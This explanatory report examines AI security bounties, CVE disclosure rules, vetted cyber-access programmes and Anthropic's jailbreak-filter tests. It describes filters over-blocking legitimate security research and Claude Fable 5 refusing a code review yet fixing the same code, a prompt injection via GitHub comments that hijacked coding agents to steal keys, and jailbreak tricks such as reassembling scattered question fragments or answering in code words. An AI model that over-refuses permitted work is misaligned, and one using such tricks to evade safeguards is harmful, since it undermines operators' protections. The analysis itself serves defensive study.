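The company's position looks stronger in the case of the alleged jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic gave a copy of the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. She told *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to review it for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then did further steps by hand. Moussouris concluded that this was "the model working as intended" for defence.

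Her reasoning is persuasive. Anyone can find the flaw by comparing insecure code with a repaired version, so a model that repairs code will inevitably reveal flaws. A developer who blocked this would also take the tool away from people trying to protect their software.

However, Anthropic chose the reviewer, so this wasn't an independent appeal. Fortune (2026) relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that involving Moussouris might have inflamed tensions and triggered the restrictions. The source said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". An outside reviewer can't settle much unless both sides accept the reviewer beforehand.

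### What a CVE identifier does

Even when a company accepts and fixes a flaw, the public may never hear of it. The main public record is the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier so that the vendor, its customers and the makers of scanning tools know they are discussing the same problem. Organisations also use the catalogue to see which of their programs need updating.

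The researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that comments on GitHub could hijack AI programming tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported. Guan told Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic confirmed that the attack could steal access keys, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 in November. GitHub first called the flaw in its own tool a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. These details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, which also found that none of the companies had issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory.

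The $100 is surprisingly low for a flaw with a near-maximum severity score. But Anthropic's current policy offers that amount for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation, and it did update its documentation after Guan's report. A company may therefore agree with a researcher about how severe a flaw is but not about what kind of problem it is.

Guan objected mainly to the lack of an advisory. In an interview with *The Register* that ThreatCluster reproduced, Guan said some users had locked their projects to an old version of the software and might never learn that it was vulnerable. This complaint is stronger than the one about money, because an entry in the catalogue can trigger an automatic warning, while a note in the documentation reaches only people who happen to reread it.

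### How to appeal against a vendor's refusal

Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign the identifiers. Many of these authorities, including OpenAI, are vendors that assign them for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority closest to the product, usually its vendor, the first opportunity to assign an identifier. This is practical because the vendor knows which versions contain the flaw, but it also lets the vendor decide first whether its own mistake enters the public record.

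Unlike an ordinary bounty decision, this one is open to appeal. Each numbering authority answers to a "Root", an organisation that oversees a group of them. What a researcher can do depends on whether the flaw is public:

- If it is public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root has another authority assign the identifier within a further 72 hours.
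- If it isn't public and the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the researcher must go through the programme's dispute procedure.
- If it isn't public and the vendor admits the vulnerability but won't assign an identifier, the researcher can ask an authority of last resort to do so.

The dispute procedure begins with the vendor. Under the first version of the policy (CVE Program, 2022), the researcher had to submit written reasons. The vendor then had three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. A researcher who lost could appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to a council of Roots, which could decline to take the case. A second version replaced this policy in July 2025, according to VulDB, a vulnerability database that assigns CVE identifiers.

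Appeals sometimes succeed. The minutes of a January 2026 meeting of the CVE Board (2026), which approves the programme's rules, describe a vendor that at first denied that a reported issue was a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took up the researcher's case with MITRE, the non-profit that acts as a top-level Root, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't name the parties, so readers can't tell whether the product involved AI. Board members broadly agreed that clearer explanations of such decisions would prevent misunderstandings.

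MITRE can issue an identifier after a valid dispute, but this can be slow because it gives such requests no priority over the others in its growing queue. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that an engineer at Cisco expected 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 the year before.

The procedure also favours researchers who are free to publish, since the Root has to examine a public flaw whether or not the vendor cooperates, while MITRE won't publish a record for a secret flaw. A vendor that accepts requests for identifiers only under secrecy terms that would obstruct a public record loses its right to handle those requests first. But a researcher who has already signed a confidentiality agreement could still break it by requesting an identifier elsewhere.

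The CVE rules are also relevant to the argument over MCP. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product or specification, each gets its own identifier if that product or specification can be used securely. If it can't, the shared design gets a single identifier. The identifiers in OX's list went to separate products, which fits Anthropic's view that developers could have used MCP safely. This doesn't prove Anthropic right, because the current rules also recommend separate identifiers when the authority is uncertain.

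### Why jailbreaks don't get identifiers

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour from its CVE policy and directs people to report them through separate channels. Its policy follows the usual definition of a vulnerability, which an ordinary jailbreak doesn't meet.

The catalogue's definition is a little broader. It includes behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a company that forbids its model to explain how to make a pathogen arguably has such a policy. The programme also tells numbering authorities not to refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. Together, these two provisions could support a reasonable case for cataloguing a universal jailbreak.

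But another rule weighs heavily against it. Getting around a detection method known to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A filter for dangerous answers is one such method, so a jailbreak that exploited a specific coding mistake in the filter would have a better chance of qualifying than one that used wording the filter didn't recognise.

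NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, argues that attacks on model behaviour should be treated as problems with the surrounding system. If an attacker extracts training data through carefully chosen questions, for example, NVIDIA says the model is behaving as expected and the system's operator should add protection. The CVE programme's AI working group has taken a similar view, telling the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. It has drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE identifier.

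Leaving jailbreaks out also makes practical sense, because people mainly use CVE records to learn what they need to update, and users of a hosted model have nothing to update. OpenAI assigns identifiers to important flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Most flaws in hosted ChatGPT will therefore never appear in the catalogue, whether or not they involve the model.

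A researcher could still test the exclusion by publishing a jailbreak. The CVE rules treat a vendor's advance notice that it won't assign identifiers as a refusal, so a Root, not OpenAI, would have to decide whether the jailbreak was a vulnerability. The Root would probably say no because of the rule about imperfect detection.

A public catalogue separate from the CVE list could record serious jailbreaks without treating them as ordinary software flaws. Without one, outsiders have to rely on whatever the labs and researchers are willing or permitted to publish.

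### What researchers may publish

The table compares the labs' rules on publication. The entry for OpenAI's security bounty comes from its 2024 terms, and the others date from 2025 or 2026.

| Programme or policy | What researchers must keep secret | When they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bug bounty | The flaw's existence and all details | After written confirmation, with no deadline for giving it |
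| Anthropic model safety bounty | Jailbreaks, including resolved ones, and details of the questions, models and safeguards | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI security bounty | Details of the flaw | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days of the report |
| OpenAI CVE policy | Details of the flaw while OpenAI works on a fix | On a timetable agreed once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place |
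| OpenAI biology bounty | Whatever its non-disclosure agreement covers | According to the agreement |

Anthropic says in its public bounty that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the right is hard to use if Anthropic doesn't reply, because the policy sets no date after which researchers may publish without its agreement. OpenAI's 90 days are only a target, so a researcher who publishes on day 91 without permission would still be breaking the rules, though they can point to the missed target when asking for permission.

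Neither rule clearly covers a report that the company has rejected. Anthropic's ban applies to "a discovered vulnerability", so if Anthropic has decided that no vulnerability exists, a researcher could reasonably conclude there is nothing to keep secret. Explicitly allowing people to publish rejected reports would remove the doubt and give reviewers a reason to read carefully before closing a report as out of scope.

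Anthropic's private jailbreak programme is much stricter. Under the terms on Anthropic's support site, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to disclose almost anything else about it, including who the other participants are. Anthropic may use, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so a participant could still need consent to discuss their own jailbreak after Anthropic has published it.

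Anthropic's two programmes also differ on whether researchers may warn other companies. Under the public bounty, researchers may report similar flaws to other organisations, and Anthropic promises never to restrict this. Participants in the private programme may not disclose a jailbreak outside it without consent. Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models, so warning other developers could be most useful for these flaws.

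### Should a biological jailbreak stay secret after the fix?

The case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is very strong. Exploiting a software flaw often takes skill, but anyone can copy and paste a published jailbreak. Publication also does little to help users protect themselves, because only the developer can repair the safeguards. Delaying publication by a few weeks does the public very little harm compared with what one successful misuse could do.

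A fix reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The developer may have blocked only the exact wording the researcher submitted, so that a close variant still works, and other companies may not have fixed their models. Details of the filters or the test questions could also show an attacker where the defences are weakest.

Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts, however. If nobody may discuss resolved jailbreaks, outsiders can't tell how many participants have found, how long each one worked, or whether the same weakness keeps returning. Even a published total would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people looked and for how long, since three universal jailbreaks in a year would be worrying if 20 people had spent a few hours looking but rather reassuring if 2,000 had looked for months. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking whether a repair works and from using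 past failures to build better defences.

Secrecy also protects the company's triage decisions from criticism. Anthropic sets the payment for a jailbreak using an internal scoring guide, according to its "sole criteria and discretion". A participant who thinks the score is wrong can't show the jailbreak to an independent expert without permission. Rehberger, FireTail and OX had no formal appeal either, but they could publish and let others judge. Anthropic reversed its decision on Rehberger's report within days, though publicity may not have been the reason.

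Rehberger's post explained the attack and included a video, but withheld the exact text that made it work. A lab could make a similar compromise on resolved biological jailbreaks by publishing when it received each report, which model was affected, what share of the test questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, how much the lab paid and when it fixed the problem. It could share the method in confidence with other developers and a few outside experts. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the dates and scores, but the public could see whether the safeguards were improving. Anthropic's ban on disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent is therefore broader than the danger requires.

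## Who decides who may use AI models for security research?

AI labs also judge research on systems that belong to other people. A bug hunter who wants to test a hospital's booking system needs the hospital's permission, which no lab can give or refuse. But if she plans to use Claude or ChatGPT for the work, the lab's filters may block her requests until the lab has vetted her. The safe harbours for testing a lab's own products don't help her, because they offer protection from being sued by the lab, and what she needs is for the model to answer her requests.

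### Why the filters block honest testers

The labs started vetting people because their models had become good at hacking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when its models could already work alone on a complex task for hours or even days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer who plans to repair a program or a thief who plans to break into one. OpenAI therefore decided to also look at who was asking.

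In April, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely, and gave it to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own scheme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had also become more cautious, saying its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planning to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

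People without approval can still do a good deal of security work. Both companies let any customer use their models to review code and patch known flaws, so SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) probably overstates the limits when it reports that the filters on OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts. People without approval run into trouble when they try to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

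At OpenAI, a monitoring system can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and the model can also decline to help. Approval loosens some of the monitoring, but OpenAI warns that approved users may still run into both monitoring restrictions and refusals.

Even a small error rate can be a serious nuisance for a researcher who uses an agent. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 200, and an agent makes 200 requests during a long test. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. But they probably aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one step of a project is likely to block the next. Some projects would then run without trouble while others would hardly run at all.

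The labs also have an incentive to block too much. If a criminal uses Claude to shut down a hospital, Anthropic will get much of the blame and may be sued. But if the filter stops a tester who would have found the hospital's flaw before an attacker did, nobody is likely to trace the attack back to the filter.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, offered one level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. The table is based on the early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw.

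| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | One for an individual, no default limit for an organisation | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
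| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers forbid some activities outright, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

To get Defense Access, an individual describes the work and shows a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for much more evidence for Red Team Access. A company's in-house team must identify its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that the company takes security seriously. A recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year satisfies the last requirement. The team must also provide professional certifications,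 published work or a redacted test report.

An established testing firm applying to Anthropic for access needs only one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vendors' decisions about issuing CVE identifiers can therefore affect who gets access. Anthropic issued no identifier for Aonan Guan's attack on its programming tool, for example, so a testing firm that had discovered the attack would have had no CVE credit for it to cite in its application.

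Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't say whether the government can veto applicants or only advise on them. In October it said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States. A European firm that tests power grids may therefore depend on an American review, even if its own government and the grid's owner have approved the test. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic access scheme, moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

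The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of replying to all applicants within seven business days. The target is now shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are currently taking longer than the target because of high demand. Anthropic has also begun to accept applications from companies that want to build defensive products on the models, provided that their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

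In October, Anthropic's page for the programme listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants can't do much about some of these, but the list gave those who were rejected an idea of the possible reasons. Anthropic had removed the list from the page by December, which makes its decisions harder to understand.

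### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's scheme is now part of a security product line called Daybreak, and since August 2026 it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters for defensive work such as malware analysis, assessing reported flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to models OpenAI specialised for security work. The most advanced of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red.

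An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires the applicant to be at least 18, have a paid plan, and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The applicant then goes through an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Requiring the key is sensible because a thief who took over a vetted account would gain its privileges. Completing all the steps doesn't guarantee approval.

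Individuals approved under Blue still get OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with standard filters, according to OpenAI's guidance from late 2026. They therefore have to choose between the best model with standard filters and an older one with looser filters. In contrast, Anthropic's Defense Access includes its recent Mythos models with adjusted filters. Anthropic was the stricter of the two in April, but by December it offered individuals a kind of access that OpenAI reserved for organisations. Neither company publishes error rates in its guidance, so it is hard to say which filters block legitimate research more often.

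### A bug hunter with her client's permission

Suppose a small medical software company hires an independent bug hunter who has no company of her own. It gives her a signed letter allowing her to break into its test server during the next two weeks. She wants a model to help her find flaws in the source code, check which are real, and write an exploit to show how far an intruder could get.

| Task | What she needs at Anthropic | What she needs at OpenAI |
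|---|---|---|
| Review the source code | An ordinary account | An ordinary account |
| Check whether a suspected flaw is real | Defense Access, and separate approval for client work | Daybreak Blue |
| Write an exploit and break in | Red Team Access, which individuals can't get | Daybreak Red, for which individuals can't apply |

At Anthropic, Defense Access covers "internal use", which means work on one's own systems. Anthropic also counts bug bounty research as internal if the researcher does it independently and not for a client, so she could check the same flaw under Defense Access alone if the software company had a public bounty. But the company has hired her and given her written permission, so the work is external and needs a second approval. Using her access for a client without that approval could get her removed from the programme.

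The second application is for a "managed service", in which the applicant's staff use Claude and the customer sees only the finished work. The form asks for the name and title of a company officer who will sign off. It is unclear whether a person with no company can fill it in. If she can, and both applications meet their target times of two days for Defense Access and about a week for the managed service, she would have about five days left to do the test.

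One reason to treat client work differently is that anyone can look up the rules of a public bounty, while Anthropic would have to contact the client to verify a private letter, which a criminal can forge in minutes. But Anthropic doesn't ask for the letter in the managed-service application, so the extra step does little to establish whether the client has agreed. It mainly establishes how the service works and who is responsible for it.

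Her client can't apply for her, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. She could register a company, which might qualify for Red Team Access if it earned a CVE credit in its own name and had the required security controls. Without such a credential, the company would have to be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers, so she couldn't qualify alone, even though her skills and her client's permission would be the same.

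The letter has a clearer role under OpenAI's rules, which let participants test systems they don't own only if they have explicit authorisation, as she does. OpenAI also bans "customer-facing workflows", which could worry a freelancer. The most natural reading is that her client may not use her access, but she may test its server and send it a report. Otherwise there would be little point in allowing tests of other people's systems.

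But her letter doesn't get her into Red, however clear it is. OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception, but they can't apply for it directly. This could help a well-known researcher with contacts at OpenAI, but probably not someone just starting out.

Both schemes mainly check the person or organisation, not the permission for each test. A vetted participant could still attack a system without its owner's consent, at least until the lab noticed. The identity check and stored records are a real deterrent because they would make that person easier to catch, but they can't show in advance that a test is authorised.

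### What she can do if a lab refuses

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this if their circumstances have changed or they have better evidence. In the meantime, they keep any lower tier they qualified for. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document, but it is not much of an appeal, because Anthropic doesn't promise that someone new will review the application, and an applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected can't easily tell which evidence to improve.

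OpenAI's process is more rigid. An applicant who fails the identity check can try again if the system allows it. If she still fails, customer support can't overturn the decision or explain the checks. OpenAI has a reason to keep the checks secret, since explaining them could help a fraudster do better next time. But secrecy wouldn't prevent a second employee from reviewing the decision in private.

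Researchers can lose access through a company's mistake rather than their own. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and called the problem "our error", but the people who lost access had to apply again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining it. OpenAI may have been right to recheck accounts it had not verified properly, but it could have reviewed these people's applications first or let them finish work in progress.

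Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw an approved participant's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This condition offers some protection, but Anthropic decides whether it is met. A bug hunter who loses access in the middle of a contract could also lose the client.

People who have access but whose work gets blocked have a better route, because OpenAI invites them to contact support when a filter stops a clearly defensive request. It asks for the error message, the time and a short description of the task, and warns them not to send targets' names or a client's confidential data. This is good advice, but it can leave support staff without the facts that would show the work was legitimate.

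OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their filters block work they mean to allow. OpenAI warned developers and security professionals about this when it launched Trusted Access, and said it was still adjusting its policies and classifiers. Anthropic tells even approved users to expect some wrongful blocks while it tries to reduce them. Phrasing can also affect whether a request is refused. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused to review insecure code but agreed to fix it. A filter that responds to phrasing will inconvenience honest people who describe their work plainly, and may let through people who disguise their requests.

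It is hard to judge how common these problems are because neither OpenAI's guidance nor Anthropic's discloses how many people have applied, what share the companies have approved, or how often the filters block legitimate work. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals referred to a planned expansion, not a count of approvals. A long queue for Red Team Access shows that many organisations want it, but not what share of applicants Anthropic rejects. The companies could publish these figures without helping attackers, and break them down by country and type of applicant to show whether independent researchers do worse than large firms.

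### OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published on 14 April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its three principles were to make its tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse, to release them gradually so that it could learn from experience, and to support defenders with grants and free tools.

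Yet OpenAI runs the identity checks, writes the criteria and makes the final decision. The most charitable interpretation is that it objects to staff picking favourites and wants rules that treat everyone alike. It promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it would automate more of the process over time. Admitting every adult who proved their identity would come close to this, because OpenAI would still have written the rule but would not be choosing among individual defenders.

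OpenAI's current scheme is further from the ideal. OpenAI considers, among other factors, "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A major security company can easily make that case, but a volunteer who maintains one obscure but important program may struggle to. OpenAI also closes Red to individual applicants and excludes some regions altogether. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days after the principles, describes the practice better when it says that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

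Vetting is most useful when OpenAI's model is much better than the alternatives, which is also when wrongly refusing a defender does the most harm. The checks may then stop real attacks, but a defender who fails them loses something important. OpenAI could reply that people it rejects can still defend themselves with its ordinary models or somebody else's. When it launched Trusted Access, it predicted that many capable models would soon be widely available, including ones that people could download and run themselves. But this reply also weakens the case for vetting, because if an equally good model is freely available, criminals can use it too, and OpenAI's checks will achieve little.

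OpenAI should still limit who can use its strongest hacking tools. Someone has to control access to a model that can break into a badly protected hospital, and the companies took on that role when no public body was offering to. But OpenAI's own principle gives rejected applicants a good argument for an explanation and a proper appeal.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The labs also use their most capable models for their own security research, and no outsider vets the labs the way they vet their customers. As a result, in December 2026 two companies held secrets about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep internet messages private and prove who sent them.

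Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of this cryptography in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

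Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't work for a mathematical method, because the method has no vendor and thousands of organisations may have built it into their products. The companies told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings.

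Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, since nobody can repair the whole internet in a few weeks. The companies' refusal to name the algorithms is harder to judge. Naming them would show attackers where to look, and most organisations don't need the names, because the recommended remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards whatever they use now. But some organisations, such as makers of pacemakers or railway signals, might need years to replace everything, and they would like to know what to replace first.

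Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its researchers used Claude to attack two other cryptographic methods: HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic described both attacks publicly and noted that neither affected any system in use. The July and December decisions fit a sensible rule of publishing when nobody depends on the method and holding back when many people do. However, Anthropic applied the rule to its own discoveries, and in December nobody outside a small group could check the result.

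The secrecy also made official statements hard to interpret. On 2 December, three federal bodies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but few readers could have worked that out at the time.

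Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing papers on possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Those papers were unrelated to the secret findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, described how people online, lacking details, speculated in increasingly dire terms, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking, but the public had to rely on unnamed sources for that reassurance.

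### Did the NSA ask the labs to stop?

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the story relied on unnamed sources and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

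Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work, but it was unclear whether all three companies paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that the NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December and denied slowing AI.

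OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November, around the time of the alleged request. Chen may have been responding to the NSA or reached the same conclusion independently. Together, the reports make it likely that officials asked for some kind of restraint, but they don't establish how firm the request was or whether Anthropic complied.

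In their joint statement, the companies argued against slowing legitimate research. Cryptographers come to trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and adversaries will keep looking for weaknesses whatever American labs do. But the companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers develop such attacks so that the world can abandon weak methods in time. Neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's lists this work among the activities that approval allows. Unless the companies allow it, the people who can study these weaknesses with the best models will mostly be the companies' own employees and people the government selects.

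The NSA may already have more influence over the labs than the public realised. VandeHei reported that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than was known and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the handling of the cryptographic findings was smart. In Bovens's terms, the labs seem to be explaining themselves to a body that can question them and impose consequences. But outsiders can't tell what standards the NSA applies. It also has a conflict of interest, because a code-breaking agency can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Its public advice in this case counts against the suspicion that it is acting on that interest, since every organisation that moves to the new standards makes the old weaknesses less useful to spies.

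## How well do bounties find the flaws that matter?

Bounties have found hundreds of flaws in AI products. It is much harder to tell how many serious ones they miss, because labs usually publish what testers found but not how many people looked or for how long. Anthropic, however, has published estimates of the effort as well as the results for tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with weapons.

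### Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak filters

About 800 people applied to join Anthropic's invitation-only bounty of 2024, and 405 were admitted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 183 of them did much testing. Testers tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program compared each answer with those from a version of the model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as those did.

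No tester got answers to all ten questions. Testers submitted 113 reports, of which nine passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. But this round tested prototype filters that would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, probably too many refusals for a product Anthropic could sell.

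In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which anyone could try to get past its filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. On the last two days four entrants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company did not announce a prize until the third day. All four successes came after that, but by then the entrants had also had more time to learn how the filters worked.

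*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later rounds Anthropic ran on newer filters. The table shows all the published results. A dash means the published account gives no payment total.

| What people tested | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found by participants | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype filters, 2024 | About 4,720 hours | 0 | $95,000 |
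| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus a borderline case | $55,000 |
| Separate filters for questions and answers, on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 4 | – |
| One filter that reads both together, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 1 | – |
| Cheaper two-stage filters, on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 0 with as much detail as an unguarded model | – |
| Filters designed for everyday use, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 | – |

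The testing led to better defences. Cunningham and colleagues identified two tricks that beat the separate filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking document and ask the model to reassemble them, or have the model answer in code words that a filter reading only the answer wouldn't recognise. Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the answer alongside the question. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks.

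The newest filters also flagged only 0.05% of requests in a trial on real traffic, so they are far more usable than the 2024 prototype. The evidence that they are harder to beat is weaker than the table suggests. If people still found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a round of 198,000 queries would find about 1.1 on average, and would find none about 32% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare.

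The bounty on the two-stage filters is the clearest example of what a bounty can miss. Participants sent 569,000 queries without getting fully detailed answers to every question, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, though it did so in a footnote.

The tests made the attackers' job easier than it would be in real life in some ways. Participants learned from the grader whether their answers were good enough, while a would-be poisoner without training might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the public demonstration, whereas it could update a real product after noticing an attack. But participants in 2024 could collect the reward once their answers were half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they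 had little reason to look for anything worse.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasoned that a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten independent steps, it gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time. This is a good argument about novices, but a trained chemist may be stuck on just one step. Anthropic also paid for partial successes in 2024 and included them in the published results, so the narrow goal hid less than it might have.

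### OpenAI's counts of rewarded reports

OpenAI's bounty page on Bugcrowd shows the number of rewarded reports and the recent average payment. In the programme's first days in April 2023, the average was $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300, Fortune (2023) reported. By mid-June, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*.

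OpenAI had rewarded 209 flaws by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It therefore rewarded about as many in that year as in the previous two. By then it had more products and a higher top reward, and researchers had better AI tools, so the increase doesn't show that its software was getting worse. The average payment over the three months to late March 2026 was $590.95, DIGIT reported. A lower average could mean that serious flaws were becoming rarer or that people were reporting more minor ones.

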